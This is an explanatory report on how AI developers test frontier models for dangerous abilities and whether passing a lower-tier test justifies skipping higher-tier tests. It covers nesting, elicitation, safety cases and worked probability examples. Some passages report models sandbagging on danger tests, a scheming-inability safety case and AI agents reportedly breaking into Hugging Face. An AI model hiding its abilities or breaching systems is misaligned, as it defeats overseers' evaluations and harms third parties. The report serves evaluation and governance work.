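# When passing a lower-level danger test clears an AI model for higher levels

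## Danger levels, the tests for them, and what passing means

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. Since September 2023, a number of these companies have published policies on how to assess these abilities and what safeguards they require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which set explicit ability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

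Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two abilities involving chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model has the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It has the second if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Suppose a new model turns out to be no help to people with a basic technical background. May Anthropic skip the test for the second ability?

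Passing a lower-level danger test clears a model for higher levels only if every model with the higher-level ability also has the lower-level one, an assumption called nesting, and the test was good enough to detect the lower-level ability. The reasoning is that a model too weak for the easier job should also be too weak for the harder one.

### Tiers, thresholds and the word "pass"

A *tier* is one level in an ordered scheme of hazardous abilities. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has two, High and Critical. The *capability threshold* is the written description of the ability that places a model in a tier. The labels mean little without it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known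 threats. It is Critical if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human intervention. A test that rules out the first of these Critical abilities does not rule out the second.

The labels also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft also has a Critical level, and a model can reach it by significantly lowering the barriers to a known weapon for a low-skilled person. Under OpenAI's wording, that would probably count as High.

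Most of these descriptions depend on how much a model helps. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, so its size depends on what other tools they have in the comparison. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Measured uplift is smaller against the later baseline if the 2023 models already helped with the task.

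In this report, a *pass* is a test result that a developer takes to show that the model lacks the hazardous ability tested. A model that succeeds at a task has *solved* it, so a model passes a danger test by failing to solve it. Other writing on AI testing sometimes uses "pass" in the opposite sense. In some system cards, the long reports that developers publish alongside their models, a model "passed" a task if it succeeded at it. Anthropic's current policy describes evaluations that determine whether risk thresholds "have been passed", meaning that a model has crossed into danger.

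A *clearance* is a recorded decision that a model may be developed or released without the safeguards that a given tier requires. Passing a test is evidence for that decision, which can also rest on much else. In February, Anthropic (2026) recorded on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the same entry, it conceded that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. A clearance also applies to a particular use. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

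How reliable a pass is depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into bringing out the best a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. A tester who allows only one attempt will most likely record a pass, even though an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, namely best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in steps before it answers). Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low.

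Testers can rarely use the real hazardous activity, so they use a *proxy task*, a safer or cheaper task that stands in for it. For example, growing a harmless microbe may stand in for growing a dangerous one. Proxies are often easier than the real activity, which leads to *saturation*, where models solve nearly all of a test. A saturated test can no longer produce a pass, so the developer loses a way of showing that the model is safe. Saturation doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, though, since the real activity may still be beyond it.

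### Two kinds of ladder

The word "lower" is ambiguous too. It can refer to levels of danger, such as High and then Critical, or help with a known weapon and then the development of a new one. It can also refer to how much realism and effort a test involves, compared with other tests for the same danger. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR describes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included tests at different points on this second scale: a measure of the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions; a test of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen; and uplift trials, which looked at how helpful the model was to novices. A developer can easily rerun a question set on every new model, whereas a trial needs recruits, supervision and time.

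On both ladders, a developer might infer that a model that cannot do the easier task cannot do the harder one, but this inference can be wrong for different reasons. A developer who reasons from a question set to laboratory work assumes that the work requires whatever the questions test. That assumption is false if the questions require recall of details that a real attacker would look up. A developer who reasons from known weapons to new ones assumes that a model with the more dangerous ability also has the less dangerous one. That assumption is false if some model can help experts well but teaches beginners poorly.

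Two inferences that are easy to treat as one need separate evidence. The first is that a model that does badly on the questions cannot help a novice. The second is that a model that cannot help a novice cannot replace a specialist, and evidence for the first inference does not support it.

### Why developers reason upward

The best reason to use an easier test is that a developer learns little from giving a weak model a hard one. A model far below the threshold will score close to zero, and so will one that is somewhat better. An easier test distinguishes them, costs less, and should give an earlier warning.

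Testing a model at a higher danger level can take a great deal of expert labour and still end in a judgement call, which gives developers of weaker models a strong incentive to rely on a lower-level test instead. One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with a system card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. To judge whether the model could replace rare specialists, Anthropic had participants, including a team of experts on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), work with it on demanding scenarios. Graders scored the reports and estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. Yet no report scored above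 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but objected, fairly, that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have reversed the verdict.

Some higher-level tests are also dangerous to build. If a model solved a fully realistic test of whether it can design a new pathogen, the tester would then have the design. Other tests do not exist yet. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because the other fields are harder to assess.

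### Three situations to keep apart

A model passes the lower-level test when the developer looks for the easier ability and does not find it. Only then does the question arise of whether the model is also clear at higher levels. The margin of the pass matters too. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the model had to be below them by some margin.

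If a model does not pass at the lower level, the developer cannot infer that it would pass at the higher one, so the higher level needs its own test. The largest Claude models are now in this position. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the two biological levels CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, meaning it could help a person with a basic background make a known weapon, and judged separately, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

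The higher tier then needs a separate test, which may not give a clear result at first. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model, Astra, so the model had neither passed nor been found dangerous. OpenAI ran further evaluations, and on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack.

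In the third situation, which news reports blur most easily, the model did not pass at the lower tier, the developer added safeguards, and the model went on sale. The release shows that the developer considers the lower-tier danger under control. It is not evidence about the higher tier, because safeguards restrict what users can get out of a model without changing its abilities. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 rules took account of this. Anthropic could release a model beyond the existing threshold under stronger protections, named ASL-3, only if it also carried out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger still. OpenAI's tiers also differ in timing. High calls for safeguards before release and Critical calls for them during development, so protections that arrive at launch come too late for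 a Critical model.

### The schemes in late 2026

| Developer | Policy and version | Names of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-1); Novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-2); Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; Automated R&D in key domains |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | High; Critical |
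| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, as excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | Critical Capability Levels, for example "CBRN uplift level 1" |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Google DeepMind row shows the version that METR surveyed in December 2025.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the old labels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a second set of tiers, which also covers manipulation and loss of control. At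 the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers share a series of thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These thresholds would rank models by general ability and would not be tied to particular weapons or attacks.

In Anthropic's list, only the two weapons thresholds are a lower and a higher level of the same danger. Automated R&D has no lower level, though Anthropic remarks that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. A model's test results can only partly settle whether the automated R&D threshold has been met, because Anthropic counts it as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly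 explains.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its judgement in a system card that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have counted the threshold as met for Mythos 5.2 too. On either view, a developer can now enter a tier based on a forecast while officially judging that its newest model does not meet the threshold.

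## The argument from a lower tier to a higher one, and its arithmetic

A developer that clears a model because it is too weak to do serious harm is making an *inability argument*. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out the standard form of this argument in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Clymer and colleagues compare the arguments open to an AI developer with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. He may be in jail, he may be honest, the head of the security firm may vouch for the diamond, or he may be an infant. An inability argument is like the last reason, because an infant could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it. The developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe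 in any realistic setting, even if published without any restrictions.

The argument has six steps:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to solve them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The model cannot solve the proxy tasks, even after testers fine-tune it on them (train it further, for example on records of people doing the tasks).
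4. This fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable throughout its deployment, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers, and as the model, at finding harmful strategies.

Only step 3 is a test result. The other steps are judgements about attackers, training methods and the future, and an error in any of them invalidates the conclusion, however badly the model scored. Step 4, for example, could be wrong because fine-tuning might leave an ability hidden. Clymer and colleagues give several possible reasons: the model may be able to solve the task in a way that the human demonstrations do not show, the training may go wrong, there may be too little data, or a sufficiently advanced model may resist the training. They add that researchers do not yet understand the method's assumptions well.

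Step 2 already contains an inference from an easy task to a hard one. Clymer and colleagues consider the danger of a model that copies itself across the internet and earns money until it has real power. Their example of a proxy task is using a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A model that cannot open the account presumably cannot carry out the larger scheme. A developer with a single tier therefore makes this kind of inference once, and a developer with two tiers makes it twice.

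Clymer and colleagues rate these arguments as strong in practicality and in the confidence they can give, but weak in carrying over to more capable models. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, in which case developers could no longer argue that it lacks them.

### A template for cyberattack

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through the argument for cyber risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The table follows their example from top to bottom. Capture-the-flag challenges are exercises in which the player must break into a target system to find a hidden string.

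| Step | Example in the template | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | If the model gives no such help in this or the other listed scenarios, conventional cyberattack poses no unacceptable risk |
| Proxy tasks | Two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them | A model below the threshold on both suites cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" |
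| Test settings | Automated runs, automated runs with human oversight, or trials with human users | The settings cover the ways in which this person might use the model |
| Results | Scores below the threshold, with a record of how the testers elicited them | The model lacks the ability, and the testers did not merely fail to bring it out |

To justify the threshold for the proxy tasks, evaluators need to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would do on the same challenges with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to find out by experiment, but they warn that volunteers may lack the motives of real attackers and face different constraints. They also record *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim may be false despite the evidence for it. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. Another is that the list of risk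 models may have gaps because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

The developer drops the higher tier from testing when it chooses its risk models. Goemans and colleagues consider actors ranging from novices to well-resourced states, and targets ranging from soft ones to hardened infrastructure. They say developers need not test every combination but should evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because if the model cannot enable these, "it is unlikely that there is another area of high concern". This is their whole inference from a lower tier to a higher one. They ask developers to justify their choice of risk models with outside research or review, but their template has no separate claim, backed by its own evidence, that harder attacks require the abilities that easier ones do.

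Goemans and colleagues treat new kinds of cyberattack separately from conventional ones, because developers may be unable to foresee them and so cannot write tests for them. The developer relies instead on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sketches possible supporting claims, with invented details: the developer would detect a new type of attack and withdraw the model within seven days, and no new type of attack in the past has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. One defeater in the sketch is that staff might not follow the emergency plan under pressure. A lower-tier pass therefore gives almost no support for the part of a higher tier that covers new types of attack. That support has to come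 from monitoring, which is a safeguard and doesn't show that the model is incapable of such attacks.

### The four conditions

A pass at the lower tier supports clearance at the higher tier if four conditions hold.

*Nesting* is the assumption that every model with the higher-tier ability also has the lower-tier ability. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) states this assumption openly and proposes building safety policies around "precursory capabilities", smaller components that a model must have before it can reach more advanced abilities. Nesting is true by that definition, but the developer must still show that the ability it tests is a component of the one it fears. Writing working code is plausibly a component of running a cyberattack without help, but it is less obvious that explaining laboratory technique to a beginner is a component of advising a specialist.

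Claims that a harm requires a given ability can be weaker than they look. Google DeepMind argued in one safety case that a model with goals its developer did not intend would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) gave the counterexample of the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

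The *miss rate* is the probability that a test wrongly passes a model that has the ability, and it has to be low. It depends on elicitation and on how well the proxy tasks represent the real activity. A lower-tier test has one miss rate for models that have only the lower ability and another for models that have both the lower and higher abilities, and the difference between the two is important.

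The argument also needs a sufficient *safety margin*, the distance between the test score that triggers action and the ability that would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with a series of easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is then the gap in difficulty between the hardest version the model can solve and the dangerous task itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a different practice, in which developers fix a buffer in months or in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms), then choose a test result that should indicate that the model is still that far from the threshold. Goemans and colleagues rely on the margin to cover both attackers who keep better prompting methods to themselves and states that could fine-tune a model on private collections of software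 vulnerabilities. A margin wide enough for either problem alone may be too narrow for both.

Finally, the argument holds only if nothing relevant changes in the model or its tools after the test. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot help to make a biological weapon until it is trained further on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, from which it infers the missing steps. The model's surroundings can change too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists open doubts about one safety case. One doubt rated high is that tools, memory, accumulated context and *scaffolding* (software that organises a model's work) might add a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked. Developers can watch for such changes, but watching helps only if they can still withdraw the model, which they can't do once they have published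 its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

If the four conditions are independent, a developer who is 90% sure of each is only about 66% sure that all of them hold. To be 95% sure of all four, the developer would need to be 98.7% sure of each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did the same calculation for a seven-part fragment of a cyber safety case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% in each part. If a condition fails, the developer loses a reason for thinking the model safe, but the failure doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

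Safety engineers tend to distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. The inventors of the method Barrett and colleagues used also warn that its absolute values mean little and that it should be used to compare arguments. The calculations below are useful in the same way.

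### What a pass does to the probabilities

Nesting by itself guarantees one thing. If every model with the higher ability also has the lower one, then the models that have the higher ability and pass are a subset of the models that have the lower ability and pass:

P(higher and pass) ≤ P(lower and pass)

Dividing both sides by P(pass) gives

P(higher | pass) ≤ P(lower | pass)

After a pass, the model is no more likely to have the higher ability than the lower one. This holds however bad the test is, but a bad test leaves the probability of the lower ability high, so the bound does little to rule out the higher one.

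In an invented example, a developer thinks before testing that there is a 70% chance its new model has neither the lower nor the higher ability, a 25% chance it has only the lower one and a 5% chance it has both. A model with neither ability passes the lower-tier test 90% of the time and fails the other 10%, which is a false alarm. A model with only the lower ability passes 20% of the time. A model with both passes only 2% of the time, since it should find the lower-tier tasks very easy.

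| The model has | Probability before the test | Chance of a pass | Probability of this and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | 70% | 90% | 63.0% |
| Lower ability only | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Both abilities | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 68.1% |

After a pass, the probability that the model has the higher ability is 0.1 divided by 68.1, or 0.15%. The probability that it has the lower ability is 5.1 divided by 68.1, or 7.5%. The inference upward works very well here, because the pass leaves hardly any chance that the model has the higher ability, even though there is still a real chance that it has the lower one.

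Now suppose that weak elicitation makes the test miss models with both abilities as often as it misses models with only the lower one, 20% of the time instead of 2%. The entry for both abilities in the last column rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the total rises to 69%. A model that passes now has a 1.4% probability of having the higher ability, about ten times what it was. The inference depends on how often the test misses the strongest models, but a developer who checked the test against a mixed group of dangerous models would see almost no difference, because the average miss rate over all models with the lower ability rises only from 17% to 20%.

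Suppose instead that elicitation is as good as it was at first but nesting fails, so that one in five models with the higher ability lacks the lower one. The probabilities are then 69% for neither ability, 26% for only the lower, 4% for both and 1% for only the higher. A model with only the higher ability passes 90% of the time, like a harmless one, because it lacks the ability that the test measures. After a pass, the probability that a model has the higher ability is again 1.4%.

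The two faults produce the same number but need different repairs. Better elicitation brings the number back to 0.15% if the test is weak, but barely changes it if nesting fails. Even with a perfect test, one that never passed a model with the lower ability, the probability of the higher ability after a pass would still be 1.4%, while that of the lower ability would be zero, so the inequality above would be false. A developer who suspects that nesting fails should test the higher ability directly rather than improve the lower-tier test, which cannot find models that have the higher ability without the lower one.

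The final figure also depends heavily on the developer's initial 5%. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a high final probability from weighty evidence, and one measure of weight they describe is the probability of a claim after the evidence minus its probability before. By that measure, the pass adds 22.5 points to the claim that the model lacks the lower ability (from 70% to 92.5%) but fewer than 5 to the claim that it lacks the higher one (from 95% to 99.85%). Most of the developer's confidence about the higher tier therefore predates the test. If the developer had started with a 10% chance that the model had both abilities and a 65% chance that it had neither, the final figure would have doubled, to 0.31%. The starting figure ought to rise as models improve, and a developer who keeps using an old figure will overstate its confidence after each pass.

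### When a direct test is worth its cost

Whether 0.15% or 1.4% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. Suppose that a direct test of the higher ability costs 1 unit and detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it, and that after a detection the developer adds safeguards that prevent the harm. On average, the test prevents harm equal to 0.9 times the probability of the higher ability times the harm from a mistake. The test is worth running if a mistake would cause more than 1 / (0.9 × probability) units of harm.

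| Situation after a lower-tier pass | Probability of the higher ability | Harm above which the direct test is worth running |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 0.15% | about 760 |
| Weak elicitation | 1.4% | about 77 |
| Broken nesting | 1.4% | about 77 |
| Weak elicitation and broken nesting | 2.5% | about 45 |

Without a lower-tier test, the break-even figure would be about 22. A pass on a good lower-tier test therefore justifies skipping the direct test over a wide range of harms, while a pass on a poor one does so over a much narrower range.

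These are multiples of the cost of the test, and dollar amounts make them easier to judge. In their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues counted a loss above $1 billion as severe harm. To prevent an expected loss of that size, a direct test would be worth up to $1.3 million if all the conditions hold and about $13 million under either fault. But most models with a dangerous ability might never cause the harm, which would lower the expected loss. If only one in a hundred would cause it, the sums fall to about $13,000 and $130,000, and skipping the test begins to look reasonable. For a pandemic that cost trillions, a direct test costing more than $10 million would be justified even at one in a hundred.

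The formula leaves out false alarms, delay and the hazard of building the test, all of which would raise the break-even figure. It also leaves out what the developer learns for later models, which would lower it.

### How many failed attempts make a pass

The example assumed the chances of a pass. In practice a tester has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts, and a small number supports only a weak claim. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that run of failures would have a 5% chance. The bound is 26% after 10 attempts without a success and 3% after 100. For larger counts, it is approximately 3/*n*.

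Even with a 3% bound on the success rate per attempt, an attacker who can try many times may be likely to succeed. A model exactly at the bound would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. So 100 failures cannot rule out success by an attacker who can also try 100 times and can recognise a success. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance, the tester would need about 5,800 failures in a row, or about 58 times the attacker's number of attempts. That is rarely practical on long tasks. Testing an easier task partly solves the problem, because if the real task is harder, the bound on the easier one also holds for it, with room to spare. This is the same safety margin as before, and it fails if the "easier" task tests something else.

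The bound also covers only tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's score on a standard set of questions predicts its score on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks do not come from a test set.

### The objection that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart's main objection, which larger samples would not remove, is that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that solves a task certainly has the ability, but when a model fails, there is no principled way to know whether the testers have got the best out of it. A new scaffold or prompt may succeed where all earlier ones failed. In one example they cite, new scaffolding took GPT-4 Turbo from exploiting 5% of one class of software weakness to 71%.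 A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might also pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same judgement in general terms, that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful ability. If so, even the lower-tier pass is in doubt, and any conclusion about higher tiers that relies on it is at least as doubtful.

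Barnett and Thiergart give part of the reply themselves. For misuse, only the abilities that people can bring out of a model matter, so testers do not need to find every ability if they search better than attackers do. Testers may well have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. Those advantages last only while the weights are secure, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testing meets the standard even for misuse. This reply does not apply to a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no tester found.

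This reply suits lower tiers better than higher ones. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the risk model involves unsophisticated attackers but ask for much more when the attackers are sophisticated. A developer can follow that advice, test lightly for help to novices, and get a pass that is adequate for that tier. If it then uses the pass to clear the higher tier, it assumes that experts and states can get no more out of the model than the light test did. A lower-tier test meant to support a higher-tier clearance should therefore use the elicitation appropriate to the higher tier.

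Another reply is that a developer who accepts some risk needs only a low probability that the model has the higher ability, not an upper bound. In the example, a fallible test cut that probability from 5% to 0.15%. The logic is sound, but the result depends most on the 2% miss rate for models with both abilities. Testers can measure a miss rate only on models they know to have the ability in question, so until a model with the higher ability exists, the 2% is a guess.

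The guess could be badly wrong if strong models *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse on a test than they can. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024. However, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) cites tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models sandbagged on danger tests. If every model with both abilities in the invented example hid them completely and always passed, the probability of the higher ability after a pass would be 6.8%, more than the 5% the developer started with, so passing would be a mild sign of danger.

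In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that the proxies are valid and the elicitation is adequate. Development would halt where the justification fell short. They also argue that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so the rule would stop a good deal of development. Stating the assumptions is worth doing even without the halt, because a developer that had to write down "every model that can replace a specialist can also help a beginner" would at least have to look for evidence for it.

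### Severity and difficulty

Developers usually rank tiers by how bad the outcome is, whereas nesting requires ranking them by how hard the outcome is to reach. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno and published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses ladders and gates to separate the two. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A higher gate takes more resources or expertise to reach, but Musheno stresses that its height "does not denote how bad the outcome will be". The ladder is the actor's knowledge, money, materials, staff and access, and AI adds rungs to it.

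Actors also start with different resources. An AI model cannot give an ordinary person enriched uranium, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry design its centrifuges. So a model can give a well-equipped laboratory enough help to cause a terrible outcome while leaving a novice far from able to cause a lesser one. If the lower tier concerns novices and the higher tier concerns experts, that model has the higher-tier ability without the lower-tier one.

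Musheno's account contains something close to an example. In research from August 2026, scientists used AI models of genomes to generate thousands of candidate bacteriophages, synthesised and tested nearly 300, and found 16 that worked. The work needed expert researchers, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. A model of this kind gives experts something new but is almost useless to a beginner. It is weak evidence against nesting in the models that Anthropic or OpenAI sells, because bacteriophages infect only bacteria, and a general-purpose model that can advise a virologist has probably also learned enough to explain the basics. The exception is more likely to be a specialised model, so a developer should be slow to clear such a model based on a novice test.

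Developers can answer much of the objection by drawing their tiers differently. Nesting is plausible if both tiers concern the same actor and the same kind of work, and differ only in difficulty. The skill levels in the cyber template, where a non-expert rises to apprentice and might then rise further, are an example. A step from one actor to another needs a separate test or argument. If a model can enter a tier by two routes, such as helping an expert or doing the whole job unaided, developers need to make the argument for each route.

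### Late and uneven testing

The four conditions concern one model at one moment. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of testing over time and identified two ways testing can go wrong. Testers may underestimate how dangerous models are, or they may notice too late that a model has crossed a threshold.

They place danger on a single scale, in their illustrations from 0 to 10, and give each stretch of the scale a detection rate that reflects how well the tests cover it. The testers' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects it. False alarms do not occur. The chance of completely missing that a model has crossed a threshold is then

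P(missed) = exp(−sum of rate × length)

where the sum runs over each stretch between the threshold and the model's true level. Put the threshold at 5 and let models advance to 10. In one illustration with uniform but modest testing, the chance of missing the crossing is just under 0.1; a detection rate of 0.5 reproduces this, since exp(−2.5) is 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built tests for the more severe dangers, the chance of a miss rises to 0.4. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where testing thins out, the chance exceeds 80%, even for testers whose lower-level tests are four times as sensitive.

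A developer in that position has good tests for the lower tier and poor ones for the higher. A lower-tier pass is still useful evidence. With rates of 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above, the same formula gives a model at level 10 only about a 3% chance of passing every test on the scale, including the lower ones, so a model that passes them all is probably weak. But once models stop passing the lower-tier test, the developer has to depend on the poor higher-tier tests, having had little reason to improve them while models were passing easily.

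Barnett and Thiergart also worry that precursor abilities may not appear before the dangerous ones. If both appear in the same model, nesting still holds and a good lower-tier test will still catch that model, so the developer loses only its early warning. If the dangerous ability appears without the precursor, nesting is false and the test doesn't help. More frequent testing can reduce the harm from a short warning, but not from a missing precursor.

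Bova and colleagues name competition between companies as one cause of limited testing, since a developer racing to release has little time to build tests for dangers that its current model does not pose. Another cause is motivated reasoning, in which staff dismiss the first warnings as false positives. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and their percentages are illustrative. Their single scale of danger also assumes nesting, so their model cannot show whether nesting is true. They advise splitting a fixed testing budget between tests near the level that models seem to have reached and tests for more severe dangers. A developer whose models still pass at the lower tier would therefore spend some of its budget on higher-tier tests before it needs them.

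## Anthropic's software-task checkpoint for automated AI research

In October 2024, Anthropic made it an explicit policy rule that a model's failure at easier tasks could rule out a harder ability. The rule applied to the threshold for autonomous AI research and development. A model could reach this threshold by either fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic or causing a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which means much faster growth in effective compute. Anthropic (2024) stated that if a model could not "autonomously perform a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks", this was "sufficient to rule out the possibility" that it had crossed the threshold. The hours refer to the time a human expert would need.

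A *checkpoint* is an easier ability than the threshold, and a developer accepts its absence as proof that the model has not reached the threshold. If a model reached this checkpoint, Anthropic would start testing for the full threshold and publish an update, but it did not have to add safeguards immediately. It aimed to have its ASL-3 security standard, which should stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, in place or nearly so by the time a model reached the checkpoint. Anthropic did not have to test the research ability of models below the checkpoint.

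### Why the rule was plausible

For the first route, nesting is true almost by definition. A junior AI researcher spends much of the week on programming tasks that take between a morning and a day, so a model that cannot do those tasks cannot do the job. The safety margin also looked wide. Anthropic later said the job requires coherent, self-directed work over several weeks, and a month of full-time work is about 20 times as long as the longest checkpoint task.

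The second route is less secure, because a model might speed up AI progress without being a good all-round programmer. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, combining a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements made after training. A dramatic acceleration would fit two years of such growth into one, a factor of about 1,000. To reach that through algorithms alone, a model that was brilliant at inventing training algorithms but needed engineers to write the code would have to raise the factor of 2.8 to about 80. Such a model would break the rule, but nobody had reason to expect one in 2024.

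The phrase "a wide range" is a bigger weakness, because the broader the checkpoint, the more easily a model can fall short of it for reasons that have little to do with the threshold. A model that does badly at one common kind of programming lacks a wide range of abilities, even if it excels at the kinds that AI research needs most.

### Why it did not trigger safeguards

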